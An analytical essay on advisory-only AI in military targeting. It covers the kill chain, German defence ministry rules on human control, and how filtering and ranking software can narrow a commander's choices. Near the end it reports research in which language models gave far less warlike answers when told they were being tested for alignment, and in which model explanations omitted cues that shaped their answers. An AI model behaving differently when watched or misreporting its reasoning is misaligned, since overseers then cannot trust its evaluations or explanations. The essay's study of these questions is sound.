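# AI that only advises military commanders: human judgement in targeting under time pressure

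## How AI advice enters a military decision

A military decision-support system is software that processes data and offers information, rankings or recommendations to a human decision-maker. Such systems date from the 1970s, and the early ones followed rules written by programmers, so the same input always gave the same output. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. Newer systems rely on machine learning. Developers train a program on large amounts of data, such as drone footage or intercepted phone calls, and it adjusts itself until it can pick out the patterns they want. Several armed forces now use software of this kind to help choose what to attack.

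Armed forces that adopt AI advice, including the German army, promise that a human will always make the final decision. They also want the advice because it speeds up decisions. These two aims may conflict, since a person who receives recommendations faster may have less time to judge each one.

### What the software does

Much of the work is fusion, or combining reports from many sensors into one picture. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes MetaConstellation, a product of the American company Palantir that takes in data from satellites, radars, acoustic detectors, ships' tracking signals and social media. Image-recognition models look for vehicles and buildings in the data, language models search the text, and a user can type questions in plain English.

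In detection and classification, a model marks an object in an image and labels it, for example as "tank" or "truck", often with a score for how well the object fits the label. The Pentagon's Project Maven began in 2017 as an attempt to do this for drone video that analysts had until then reviewed manually. When there are more objects than guns, software can rank the objects by threat or by how soon they are likely to move. It can also match a weapon and a type of ammunition to each target, which soldiers call weaponeering, and estimate what else the explosion would damage. For a whole unit, it can draft and compare courses of action, which are alternative plans for the commander to choose from. Companies now advertise large language models that write the accompanying briefings.

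Nadibaidze and colleagues group these uses of AI into three functions: describing what is there, predicting what will happen, and recommending what to do. One product can perform all three and may show the outputs on the same screen, although they deserve very different amounts of trust. Ogîgău-Neamțiu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, sorts military problems by how much anyone can know about the outcome. A shell's path follows from physics, and a computer given the wind, air density and barrel wear can calculate it far faster than a gunner could by hand. The label on a half-hidden vehicle is only a probability, and it is reliable only while the battlefield resembles the pictures in the training data. A forecast of where the enemy's guns will go next is even less reliable, because the enemy has strong reason to break the pattern behind the forecast.

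### Advice and autonomy

Public debate about AI in war has mostly concerned autonomous weapons. The Pentagon defines these as weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further intervention by an operator. They need not contain AI, and they are not new. The Israeli Harpy drone, which could find and destroy enemy radars by itself in the early 1990s, arguably met the definition, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026).

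*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, compares the two kinds of system. An autonomous weapon carries out a decision that people made beforehand in general terms, such as to attack any radar of a certain type in a certain area. A decision-support system gives its output to a person, who makes the particular decision. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, it attacks the bus unless something stops it, but the same mistake by a decision-support system harms nobody until a person acts on it. Autonomous weapons operate only during an attack, whereas staff can use decision support much earlier, to draw up target lists, and again afterwards, to assess the damage.

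Advisory-only AI is a decision-support system whose output has no effect on the use of force until a human acts on it. Soldiers and lawyers usually describe the human's role in terms of a loop. A human is *in the loop* when nothing happens until a person approves it, which is true of advisory-only AI by definition. A human is *on the loop* when the machine selects and attacks targets by itself and a person can only step in to stop it. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (Bode, 2025) adds that this veto may have a time limit. A human is *out of the loop* when the machine selects targets and delivers force "without any human input or interaction", according to a definition quoted in *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026).

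Whether a system is advisory depends on its settings and the operator's orders as well as on its engineering, and a commander can change settings and orders overnight. Blanchard and Bruun cite the American Patriot air-defence missile. In manual mode an operator has to order each launch, while in "auto-fire" mode the system launches without an order. Just Security describes the Altius drones made by the American company Anduril. They can fly an entire attack mission unaided, but according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator still makes the final decision on each target.

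The Pentagon's definitions apply to weapons. In mid-2026 the White House told the Pentagon to review and update the directive that contains them, and Just Security noted at the time that it was unclear how software that proposes whole courses of action would be classified.

### One target, six steps

An attack on a single target follows six steps, which soldiers call the targeting cycle or the kill chain: find, fix, track, select, engage and assess. The sequence comes from American doctrine, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) sets out in detail. The manual calls the fourth step "target" and places all six inside a longer planning cycle. The steps matter most for dynamic targeting, the manual's term for handling targets that turn up during an operation and cannot be left for the next day's plan.

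In a hypothetical case, an enemy tracked howitzer has been firing from the edge of a wood, 400 metres from a farm, and a brigade with AI decision support wants to stop it.

*Find.* A drone films the wood. A detection model marks a shape under the trees and labels it a self-propelled howitzer, with a score of 0.87. An analyst looks at the image and, under the manual, can treat the object as a potential target, hand it over to slower planning, keep looking, or discard it, perhaps adding it to the no-strike list of things the force must not attack.

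In the *fix* step, the brigade needs a firm identification and an exact position. Software compares the video with radar tracks of the shells the gun has fired and calculates the gun's coordinates. It also estimates how long the gun will stay there, say twelve minutes. The analyst confirms the identification.

*Track.* Software keeps the marker on the howitzer as it moves. If the software loses the howitzer, it raises an alert, and the brigade has to go back a step and fix the target again. A person decides whether the drone keeps watching the howitzer or goes to look at something else.

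*Select* is the laborious step. Staff have to check that the target fits the commander's objectives, that an attack would comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement, and that the target is not on any list that restricts attacks. They have to choose a weapon, estimate the damage to the surroundings, clear the area of friendly aircraft and troops, and present options to whoever has the authority to approve the attack. Software can help with nearly all of this. In the invented brigade, it ranks the howitzer third among fourteen targets, finds no match on the no-strike list, proposes six rounds from a particular battery, and estimates that fragments will not reach the farmhouse. The commander reads the proposal and approves or rejects it. She also has to weigh proportionality, the legal rule against attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the expected concrete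 and direct military advantage. Under the manual, she makes that assessment herself, informed by the damage estimate.

In the engage stage, the order goes to the battery, a fire-control computer calculates the trajectory, and the crew fires. Until they fire, someone has to keep watching for changes that would alter the decision, such as a tractor coming down the lane.

*Assess.* Software compares images from before and after. A person reads the comparison and decides whether to recommend a second attack.

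Software and people both contribute to all six steps here, but people do so mostly because the brigade has arranged its work that way. The AI would still meet the definition of advisory-only if the analyst were removed from the first three steps and the label, coordinates and ranking went straight to the commander's screen, because the definition requires only one human act, her approval. The manual allows similar shortcuts. When an aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons discovers a target, finding and fixing can happen almost at once, and coordination and approval can be much shorter.

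### Boyd's decision cycle

The targeting cycle describes an attack, but officers who explain why they want AI more often refer to the OODA loop, a general model of decisions in conflict devised by the American air force colonel John Boyd. In Boyd's account, a fighter or a commander *observes* what is happening, *orients* himself by making sense of it through his training, culture and experience, *decides* what to do, and *acts*. The result gives him something new to observe. Boyd was using the term by the mid-1970s but sketched the loop only in the 1990s, for his last briefing, according to *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop*, a post on a blog about his work.

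Two readings of Boyd lead to different hopes for AI. On the popular reading, which Ogîgău-Neamțiu follows, whoever completes the decision cycle faster gains a decisive advantage, because the opponent is always reacting to a situation that has already changed. The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS, 2025) stresses that Boyd saw advantage in disrupting how the opponent makes sense of events, not only in speed. Any software that shortens the cycle is a gain if speed is what counts, but if what counts is orientation, the work of making sense of events, a faster cycle helps only to the extent that the people in it still understand what they are looking at. Ogîgău-Neamțiu also asks whether the added speed makes up for a possible loss in orientation.

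AI shortens some of the four stages more than others. White (2026), of the US Army War College, finds that the first effect is on observing and orienting, which software increasingly merges into one stage. The F-35 fighter, for instance, combines information from its radar, cameras and data links into a single picture on the pilot's visor. In the howitzer case, these two stages correspond to finding, fixing and tracking, along with much of the staff work that follows. Software can also prepare the deciding stage by generating and ranking options, as Wood and colleagues describe, so that the commander starts from a short list. In the acting stage, orders and firing calculations get faster, but the crew still has to load the howitzer and the shell still takes time to reach its target.

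Advisory-only AI can shorten the preparation for a decision but cannot make the decision. As the other stages get shorter, the person deciding accounts for more of the total time, and White argues that at extreme speeds this step becomes the bottleneck. White expects later systems to let a person set conditions in advance and then act whenever a prediction has a high enough confidence level, which would mean they were no longer advisory.

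### The argument for advice

The case for advisory-only AI rests on leaving the judgement about whether to attack to a person. *Artificial intelligence in military decision making* (2024), a post on the law and policy blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), says that in decisions the law assigns to people, a system's outputs "can inform but must not replace human judgement". Requiring human approval is not enough to meet this standard. Bode warns that a person placed at the end of the process may provide only the appearance of control. For the judgement to be meaningful, a person must assess for themselves whether an attack is right, with the time, information and freedom to reach a different answer from the machine's.

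1. A human must approve every use of force that the AI recommends.
2. The human has time to assess the recommendation.
3. The human has the means to see that it is wrong, if it is.
4. The human is free in practice to refuse.
5. A person for whom these four conditions hold exercises meaningful judgement.

Therefore AI that only advises leaves the judgement human.

The argument is valid, so if all five premises are true, the conclusion must be true as well. Under the first premise, any attack the software recommends needs a person's approval. Under the next three, that person has the time, the means and the freedom to do otherwise, and under the fifth, that person exercises judgement. The remaining question is whether the premises are true.

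The first four are conditions: authority, time, means to check, and freedom to refuse. For the brigade commander, authority means that no battery can receive the order without her approval. If the howitzer will stay for twelve minutes, her staff needs nine to prepare the options, and the battery needs two to aim and fire, she has one minute to decide. Software that prepares the options in three minutes would leave her seven, provided nobody uses them for something else. To check the recommendation, she needs a separate source, such as the raw video or a second sensor, and she or someone beside her must know enough to tell a howitzer from a combine harvester under a tarpaulin. Her freedom to refuse depends on what happens to her if she says no once, and if she says no four times in a week.

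Of the four conditions, the definition of advisory-only AI guarantees only authority. The other three vary by headquarters and by day, and two brigades could use the same software under the same rule and differ on all three. The conclusion is about advisory AI in general, so it follows only if these conditions hold wherever armed forces use it. If they hold only in some settings, the argument supports at most a narrower claim about those settings.

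Unlike the other premises, which describe the conditions for judgement, the fifth assumes that people who are in a position to judge will actually do so. A commander could have seven minutes, the raw video, an expert beside her and a general who welcomes objections, and still approve out of habit.

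## What the German armed forces promise and what their rules require

The German army has not yet chosen an AI adviser, but its chief, Lieutenant General Christian Freuding, has promised that AI would only advise and that decisions would "always remain with the human, with the soldier". Freuding took command in October 2025, after years of overseeing Germany's arms supplies to Ukraine. He made the promise in an interview with Reuters on 25 March 2026, which appeared in The Kathmandu Post as *German army eyes AI tools to expedite wartime decision-making*. He had visited Ukrainian command posts, and he described how the Ukrainians use AI with four years of war data to work out how the enemy acted in similar situations and recommend countermeasures. He said that work that now takes hundreds of people several days could go much faster, and that conventional methods alone would never be enough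 to "break the adversary's decision-making ...".

### Speed and judgement

In April Freuding stressed speed in an interview with the broadcaster Euronews, *A 'glass-like' battlefield*. He told Urbancik that drones and sensors have made the battlefield almost transparent, and that whoever processes the data faster can decide and act faster. "In short: they win," he said. In his view, the army must therefore be faster than the enemy, which requires better command and information systems, including AI.

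A commander can use each minute that AI saves either to think or to act sooner. In the howitzer case, faster software gives the brigade commander the full seven minutes to deliberate only if she waits to fire until just before the gun drives off. If she wants to be faster than the enemy, she will want to fire earlier, ideally before the howitzer fires again, and each minute earlier leaves her one minute less to deliberate.

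The conflict is milder at higher levels of command, because most of the time savings Freuding describes are in staff work that takes days. If a corps staff received in two hours an analysis that used to take three days, the general could think about it for an entire afternoon and still be far ahead of an opponent who works the old way. That lead would shrink once the opponent had similar software, and each side would have a reason to give its commanders less time to think.

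The recommendations in Freuding's Ukrainian example also rest on forecasts of enemy behaviour, which need far more judgement than a firing calculation. Freuding wants to train German tools on data from Ukraine and from German exercises, in line with German operational principles. Yet he told Urbancik that the war in Ukraine is "not a blueprint". An officer in Lithuania, where Germany is stationing a brigade, would have to judge whether a pattern from the Donbas holds there, which takes longer than reading the recommendation.

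Vice Admiral Thomas Daum, who heads the military's cyber command, told the business daily Handelsblatt in September 2026 that the armed forces were evaluating 30 AI tools for faster battlefield decisions. He hoped for a prototype in the second quarter of 2027 and expected full introduction in 2028, according to The Straits Times' *German military evaluating 30 AI tools for introduction from 2027* (2026). Most of the candidates come from German companies. In March Freuding had said that American products might have practical advantages because other forces already use them, but in April Daum ruled out the best-known one, Palantir's Maven Smart System, for the time being. Until the prototype arrives, German practice can be judged only from what officers have promised and what the ministry has written down.

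### The ministry's AI concept

The main text is the German defence ministry (BMVg) concept *Künstliche Intelligenz* (K-9000/102), which took effect on 9 April 2026. It covers AI throughout the ministry's area of responsibility, from personnel offices to weapon systems. The public version largely follows a classified one.

The ministry shares Freuding's interest in speed. It expects AI to make combat faster and more precise, and it wants German forces to gain superiority in decision-making by overloading the enemy's command, which means confronting it with more events in quick succession than it can handle. If a soldier has to decide on each German action, as Freuding promises, the German headquarters has to handle much of that load too.

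Under the BMVg concept, humans keep control of critical decisions, and AI supports decision-making but does not decide autonomously. This is close to what Freuding told Reuters. The ministry does not define "critical". A footnote adds only that the principle applies also, and especially, to AI in personnel management. In a public summary from August 2026, Germany's armed forces, the Bundeswehr (2026), write that people should continue to make the "important" decisions. Approving an attack is surely both critical and important. It is less clear whether either word covers the analyst's decision to accept the label "self-propelled howitzer", although the commander's decision depends on that label.

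The concept also sets duties for the people who use such tools. Staff must be competent to check whether AI output is plausible, so that they can recognise faulty proposals and act accordingly. In critical areas they must keep in practice without AI, which the ministry requires because the enemy may disrupt the software. This rule should also help with checking, because an analyst who still identifies vehicles by eye every week is better placed to notice a wrong label. Everyone with access to the military's computer network needs a basic course, which the ministry wants to keep short. People who regularly use AI results in decisions need further training, including on the limits of the technology, bias and humanitarian law. Leaders have to learn when to allow, restrict or stop the use of AI, and how to defend a decision not to use it.

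These rules mostly serve the third of the four conditions, the means to check. They meet it only partly, because a plausibility check is weaker than an independent check. A plausibility check would catch a howitzer that the software had placed in the middle of a lake. But if the software mistook a combine harvester under a tarpaulin at the edge of a wood for a howitzer, only a separate source would reveal the mistake, because a howitzer in that spot is entirely plausible. The ministry asks for transparency, above all in decision support, and wants users to be able to verify results in detail where necessary, but it does not require a second source to be available when a commander approves an attack.

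An annex lists 35 examples of AI risks in five categories, and several concern advisory tools. Users may trust decision aids too much, lose skills through constant use, or hand over responsibility, although humans remain responsible for the decision and should always check the AI's contribution for plausibility. Under "loss of freedom of decision", the BMVg forbids manipulative output formats and suggestive wording, and calls for training against the harmful habit of accepting AI proposals. The list is good, and it shows that the ministry does not consider human approval a sufficient safeguard.

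None of the 35 entries concerns time pressure. The ministry calls the list incomplete and a first orientation, and it has announced a separate regulation on managing AI risks, so the gap may close. For now the gap matters because the other safeguards depend on officers having time. An officer who is well trained, sceptical and free to refuse may still be unable to open the raw video in forty seconds. The annex makes the plausibility check a constant duty but does not provide for the minutes it takes. The ministry also wants the risks of *not* using AI to be considered, including inferiority to enemy forces and people reacting more slowly than machines. A project team that followed the concept to the letter would have to consider these risks but could still overlook the danger of being too fast.

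### Control without interaction

In February 2025 Germany made a political commitment in the Paris Declaration on Maintaining Human Control in AI-enabled Weapon Systems. According to the German defence ministry's (BMVg) summary, the armed forces must develop, introduce and use AI systems with safeguards for "context-appropriate" human judgement and control over the use of military force, under a responsible chain of command. As summarised, the commitment applies to AI systems generally, so it should include those that only advise.

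In the concept's next paragraph, which has drawn the most attention, the ministry distinguishes human control from human interaction. Interaction means that a person does something while a weapon selects or engages a target, such as confirming the target on a screen. It takes place "whenever possible", but not every use of a weapon strictly requires it. How much is necessary depends on the context. Less may be enough in air combat or at sea, far from civilians and civilian infrastructure, than in a city.

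The concept's use of "possible" does not distinguish between time limits set by an attack and limits a force sets for itself. A ship's crew may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, and confirming each interception by hand may really be impossible. A headquarters that has chosen to attack sixty targets a day with a staff sized for twenty could also find that nobody has time to confirm each one. A force that chooses to work faster will therefore find more cases in which human interaction seems impossible.

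Since control is wider than interaction, the ministry has to explain what else it consists of. It admits that states have no common understanding of how to put human control into practice. Germany and France have proposed an answer, which they want all parties to the UN convention on certain conventional weapons to adopt. In their view, context-appropriate judgement and control exist when people, among other things:

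- have suitable training;
- understand how the systems work, what effects they have and how the surroundings influence them;
- can evaluate and monitor their reliability;
- set and validate the rules for their use;
- define a precise framework for their missions, including the objective, the types of target, the duration and the area;
- make sure through testing and certification that the systems are reliable, safe and predictable, and protect them from unwanted access;
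- carry out legal reviews of new weapons under Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions;
- bear responsibility for the decision to use the systems, for the settings and for any violations of humanitarian law;
- use the systems only within a responsible human chain of command.

Nearly all of the nine points on the list apply before or after an attack. None requires a person to approve an individual attack or sets a minimum time for that decision. This makes sense for a weapon that has to work without such approval, since the list is meant to keep humans in control when they don't trigger the attack themselves.

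Germany and France wrote the list for weapon systems with autonomous AI functions, and the duty that the BMVg places on itself directly below it has the same scope, so neither covers advisory tools. Extending the list to them would require changes to its conditions. Those on training, understanding and tested reliability would apply easily. The mission framework would not, because a staff may use the same tool every day, for every type of target, along an entire front. It is also doubtful whether the legal review would apply, since the concept requires it for weapon systems that contain AI, and software that ranks targets for a commander is arguably not part of a weapon. The ministry therefore has nine fairly concrete conditions for weapons with autonomous functions, but only the general principle that AI is a supporting tool, and the rules on training, plausibility and practice, for advisory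 tools.

### From the 2020 wording to the answers of 2026

The government used to describe the human role more plainly. In a 2020 reply to a parliamentary question from the Left party, it said that humans must continue to decide, control and answer for the use of a weapon "as such, with its limits and conditions". In particular, the decision on lethal force and the responsibility for it had to stay with humans. Eckert (2026) quotes the reply in *Autonome Waffen*, an article for the investigative newsroom CORRECTIV.

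Germany took a similar position in a joint paper with Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Luxembourg, Mexico and New Zealand. The eight countries supported human control over the selection and engagement of targets and wanted developers to lay the foundations for it. The German Institute for International and Security Affairs (SWP, 2021) urged the German government to work out how such control would function in practice.

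In September 2026 CORRECTIV asked the defence ministry what its new concept meant. A spokeswoman replied that humans still decide on the use of military force, but that how far a weapon's AI-supported, partly autonomous functions may operate depends on the case. For example, once a human has released it, a ship's defence system could engage incoming missiles, drones or attack boats by itself. To rescue isolated soldiers, suppressive fire, which keeps the enemy from shooting or moving, could also go ahead without further human interaction. When asked which steps of the kill chain a human must decide, the spokeswoman did not specify any and said that nobody could state in general terms what human control means in practice.

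Eckert concludes that the government now interprets human control more broadly than before. The evidence supports this, though less strongly than a first comparison suggests. The ministry's main sentence in 2026, that the decision on military force remains with humans, could have appeared in the 2020 reply. The older wording was also ambiguous. A human who decides on "the use as such, with its limits and conditions" might approve every shot or switch on a system and define where it may fire. In 2026 the ministry explicitly chose between these readings and gave examples.

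The ship example is easier to justify. The attackers are mostly machines, they set the deadline, and the concept allows less interaction in places such as the open sea. Suppressive fire is harder to reconcile with the ministry's own reasoning because it hits positions that contain people, on land, where civilians may be nearby. The need to rescue soldiers under fire explains the urgency, but not why a safeguard that the concept links to distance from civilians can be relaxed.

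Neither example conflicts with Germany's declared opposition to lethal autonomous weapons, because the BMVg defines these very narrowly. A system counts only if it is intended primarily to use lethal force against people alone, perceives, assesses and decides without any human influence or control, and learns from the result. A ship's defence system that shoots down missiles after an officer has released it falls outside this definition because its targets are not people and a human controls its use. Most definitions are wider, according to *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026), a study by the German parliament's research service. The usual definition is close to the Pentagon's, and could well cover the kind of suppressive fire the spokeswoman described if the software also picks the positions.

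### Three promises in one sentence

"The decision remains with the human" can mean at least three things: that a human approves each attack, that a human sets the limits within which a machine attacks, or that a human is answerable for whatever happens. German officials have used nearly the same words for all three.

The brigade commander could keep any of these promises when attacking the same howitzer. She could look at the proposal to attack this particular gun and approve it. She could instead authorise the battery's software to fire at any howitzer that shoots from the wood during the next two hours, provided that nothing else is moving within 300 metres. She would then have judged a class of attacks in advance, and nobody would judge each attack as it happens. Or she could be in command of the sector, learn of the attack an hour later and have to answer for it before a court. Having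 to answer for the attack gives her a strong motive to set up a careful process, but it does not show that anyone considered the farm 400 metres away.

| Statement | Human approves each attack | Human sets the limits | Human is answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government reply, 2020 | One possible reading | Yes | Yes |
| Freuding to Reuters, March 2026 | Yes, on the plain reading | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
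| BMVg concept, April 2026 | Whenever possible | Yes, for weapons with autonomous functions | Yes |
| Ministry to CORRECTIV, September 2026 | Not in its two examples | Implied | Not mentioned |

An AI system is advisory only if a person approves each attack, although a weapon that fires within limits set beforehand may still be lawful and well controlled. Freuding may be talking about software for command posts and the ministry about weapons, in which case both can be right. But such software can be connected to weapons, and the sentence about interaction applies to every use of a weapon, including one against a target that a decision-support tool has found and ranked. Freuding's "always" would rule out letting such a tool pass its targets directly to a battery under conditions a commander had set. The concept would also count against this, since AI must not decide autonomously and interaction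 should take place whenever possible, but it would leave room for argument when time is short.

Even on accountability, the text is less clear than the speeches. The annex states that responsibility for decisions stays with humans, but in its section on traceability the BMVg requires every decision to have a clearly named responsible "person or system component". This may be imprecise wording about log files. But a component cannot stand trial, so an investigator who found one named in the record would still have to look for the responsible human.

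### The dispute over flexibility

The ministry has good reasons for not requiring a human click before every shot. Its concept warns that German forces may face opponents who give machines more and more authority over engagements, which makes the battlefield faster and deadlier. The ministry also hopes AI will make up for a shortage of personnel. Jamming is another reason. *Bundestags-Studie zu autonomen Waffen* (Wiegold, 2026) describes the Bundeswehr's new loitering munitions, drones that circle until they attack. So far, a person has supervised the detection and assignment of targets, although the software does much of this work and the operator merely confirms the steps. If the enemy cuts the radio link, the drone flies its final approach without direct human influence. If the rules required human interaction until impact, the enemy could stop the attack by jamming the link.

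The law does not clearly require such a rule either. The Bundestag study concludes, in a passage that Wiegold quotes, that the law does not prescribe which decisions a human must take part in, or to what extent. The attack must comply with humanitarian law, and how much human involvement this takes depends mainly on the technology and on how well the particular weapon performs. The study does not represent parliament's position, but it weakens the claim that the ministry has abandoned a legal requirement.

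An officer who spends an hour with a map deciding where, for how long and against what a system may fire may exercise more judgement than one who confirms forty targets on a screen at ten seconds each. If so, interaction is a poor measure of control, and the ministry is right to separate the two. But the same reasoning applies to advisory AI. If a drone operator can confirm a target with little judgement, a commander can approve a list of recommendations with just as little, and the promise that a human always decides then gives less assurance of human judgement than it seems to.

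Critics object mainly to the vagueness. The legal scholar Marxsen (2026), in *Die Grenzen der Automatisierung im Krieg*, argues that human control still needs to be defined more precisely and that Germany should press hard for international rules. In MOZ's *KI-Expertin*, the AI expert Jutta Weber calls for clear limits on AI weapons. Eckert points out that a weapon could now act largely by itself and still be formally under human control, as long as a person takes part somewhere in the chain. The ministry's answers do little to ease this worry. "It depends on the context" is a reasonable principle, but the ministry gives commanders only three examples and no test for deciding whether a case is more like the ship or more like the city, and the people who will judge the context are also the ones who want to act quickly.

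Rules can set definite limits without requiring a person to approve every shot. For weapons that have lost their radio link, the study quoted by Wiegold reports proposals to restrict the weapon to a specific target that people have identified beforehand, keep the radius and time window extremely tight, and have the weapon shut down or return when it reaches either limit. Frank Sauer of the Bundeswehr's university in Munich takes this to mean that loitering munitions raise no control problem when soldiers use them correctly. The limits work because anyone can check afterwards whether the weapon stayed within them. A similar rule for advisory tools might limit how many recommendations one officer handles in an hour, or specify which source she must open before approving an attack. The ministry could still include such a rule in its planned regulation on AI risks before Daum's prototype arrives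 in 2027.

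## When advice settles the decision in advance

When AI is advisory-only, a commander's approval covers only what the software puts forward. This can limit her authority, even though authority looks the safest of the four conditions for meaningful judgement because such AI by definition needs a person's approval for every attack. She could be free to refuse every target on her screen and still have had no say in which targets, or which alternatives to attacking, appeared there.

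### From raw data to delegated action

Engineers have long graded how much of a task a machine takes over. One well-known scale, which the aviation safety site SKYbrary reprints in an article on air traffic control, starts with a person doing everything unaided. The computer suggests many ways to do the task at level 2, ranks them at level 3, and recommends one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its recommendation if a person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person objects within a set time. The article describes tools at levels 2 to 5 as decision support.

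That scale begins with options and leaves out the data behind them. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) grades automation separately at four stages of work: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Combining the scale with these stages gives six steps for the howitzer at the edge of the wood.

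| Step | What reaches the commander | What happens if she does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | All the drone video and radar tracks | No attack |
| Filtered picture | A map of the objects labelled as military | No attack |
| Ranked list | Fourteen targets in order of threat | No attack |
| Single recommendation | A proposal to fire six rounds at the howitzer | No attack |
| Default unless vetoed | The same proposal with a 60-second countdown | The battery fires |
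| Delegated action | A report after the attack | The battery has already fired |

An AI system is no longer only advisory if its recommendation to fire takes effect by default. When firing requires the commander's approval, the guns stay silent until she gives it. When the system will fire at the end of a countdown unless she objects, being busy on the radio or unable to decide has the same effect as approving. The two systems may look almost the same on screen.

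In *Guideline for the human control of weapons systems*, a paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), Sharkey (2018) uses a similar five-level scale for weapons but asks for more than human approval. Sharkey's ideal is a commander who knows the situation around the target, has time to deliberate and can quickly call off the attack. Choosing from a program's list of targets could also be acceptable, but only if the person demonstrably deliberates about them.

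The table's last column covers attacks, which require a human act at each of the first four steps. But the software can leave something out without anyone approving the omission. For omissions, then, the filter at the second step already works like delegated action.

### Options that never appear

*The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) bases its argument on what such advice leaves out. Talbert, an American reserve officer and data scientist, imagines a targeting screen full of buildings and heat signatures while the aircraft overhead have only minutes of fuel left. The AI highlights one building, and the commander now has to say yes or no to that building instead of asking what to do about the area. Talbert says that reports on Israel's Lavender system describe a similar narrowing of the decision, but that the argument does not depend on any single case.

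A policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, *AI Decision Support Systems*, makes the same point, and its example shows how easily this happens. An analyst picks a target from a ranked list and asks for strike options. The software pairs aircraft with munitions to limit the risk to civilians. When the target prepares to move, the analyst asks for new options using only the forces already in place. The software returns one with a larger blast radius and an updated estimate of civilian harm, and the commander and a military lawyer weigh that harm against the risk that the target escapes. The memo presents this as ordinary use, before it discusses failures. But every option the software generates is a strike. Following the target might avoid the larger blast without letting the target escape, yet nobody asked for that option, so the commander gets no estimate of its benefits and drawbacks.

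Software can omit something important without malfunctioning. In a training exercise where Talbert played on the enemy side, an AI system searched a hotel's camera feeds for a member of the other team. That person left by a side exit with a lowered head and a simple disguise. The system gave the camera a low priority and ranked better matches above it. The list looked complete until another sensor suggested that the person had left. An analyst then rewound the video and recognised the person's uneven walk.

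Sometimes the advice leaves out a possible interpretation of the evidence. In the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), the legal researcher Anna Rosalie Greipl discusses software that looks for threats in the way people walk. If the training data include few people with disabilities, the software may flag a disabled civilian as a threat. The operator then sees the warning without the innocent explanation, and is unlikely to think of that explanation if he already expected a threat.

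Talbert distinguishes this problem from automation bias, in which a person can see the better option but passes it over. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner that their system had classified as a fighter, killing all 290 people aboard. French and Lindsay (2022) recount in *Artificial Intelligence in Military Decision-Making* that the airliner was broadcasting civilian signals at the time, evidence that a more sceptical crew could have used. Scepticism helps a commander less when her screen omits the better option, because nothing on it gives her a reason for doubt. Experiments such as *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which tests how people treat advice on identifying a target, would not measure the effect of omitting options.

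The two problems overlap, as when a commander could open the full set of detections but never does because she trusts the list.

### Four hundred detections, twelve targets

Suppose the brigade's drones and radars produce 400 detections in one night. The software discards 230 because they score below 0.7, and another 110 because no available weapon can reach them. It ranks the remaining 60 and shows the commander the top twelve.

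She can look at the video behind all twelve in six minutes, at thirty seconds each. She rejects number 4, which turns out to be a combine harvester, and number 9, which stands next to a school. Her authority prevents two bad attacks, as promised.

Detection 213 is a long vehicle 60 metres from target 5, with a score of 0.35. The software was right to discard it as a target, because it is a bus. But the bus affects whether attacking target 5 is proportionate, and if the damage estimate leaves out discarded detections, the commander approves the attack without knowing the bus is there.

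The list also leaves out alternatives to striking. An intelligence officer might have suggested watching the howitzer until an ammunition lorry arrived, then following the lorry back to its depot. The brigade could also move its own troops out of range, or wait until the family has left the farm. Each alternative has advantages that she could weigh against those of an attack, but with a list of targets she can only approve or reject the howitzer, which makes not attacking look like a loss.

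Finding omissions takes much longer than checking proposals. Looking at the other 388 detections for thirty seconds each would take over three hours. Checking a random sample is quicker. If one discard in twenty is a mistake, a sample of twenty would take ten minutes to check and have about a 64% chance of containing at least one mistake. That could reveal a bad filter, but not the missing plan to follow the lorry, because that plan was never a detection.

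Somebody chose the 0.7 cut-off and the ranking formula. If the commander set them herself, knowing what they would exclude, she exercised judgement in advance and in general terms, much like an officer who sets the limits for an autonomous weapon. If a contractor set them two years earlier, she had no part in that choice. In either case she has authority over each attack but may still lack a real choice between attacking and doing something else.

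### Human staffs filter too

Commanders have always held authority while relying on others to filter their information, so filtering does not in itself destroy authority. Before software, a staff would have spent the night reducing 400 reports to a dozen, and the commander would have known as little about the rest as one who relies on software does now. Planners still prepare the courses of action that decision-makers compare, even around nuclear decisions, as Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) note in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. Kahn (2025) points out in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that complex military systems have increasingly kept data away from their users, partly by design. Sometimes this is clearly for the best. When a catapult launches an F/A-18 from an aircraft carrier, the pilot keeps both hands off the stick because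 the flight computer sets the angle more reliably.

This objection defeats the simplest version of the complaint, since filtering is not a fault in itself. The usual reply is that a staff is a better filter than software for three reasons, each partly true: the commander can question the staff, the commander knows its habits, and different people make different mistakes.

A commander can ask her intelligence officer what he left out and why, and a good officer will mention without being asked that something about the farm seemed odd. Software can keep a complete log of what it discards, which no officer could do from memory. A language model can answer questions about the discarded items in plain English, but it may be wrong about its own reasons. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) cites earlier research in which models' explanations omitted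 cues that had affected their answers. People also invent reasons after the fact. With a good log and time to open it, a commander may be able to examine a filter at least as well as she can examine an officer.

An army can learn a model's habits by testing it thousands of times, which it cannot do with an officer who will move to another post in two years. The tests help only if the model behaves the same way afterwards. Chupilkin asked 20 recent language models how willing they would be to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. The scenarios varied in the chance of success, domestic support, civilian and military victims, and economic cost. In half of the 12,800 trials, the prompt began with the extra sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values". This sentence lowered average willingness from 20.7 to 7.3, with a drop in all 20 models.

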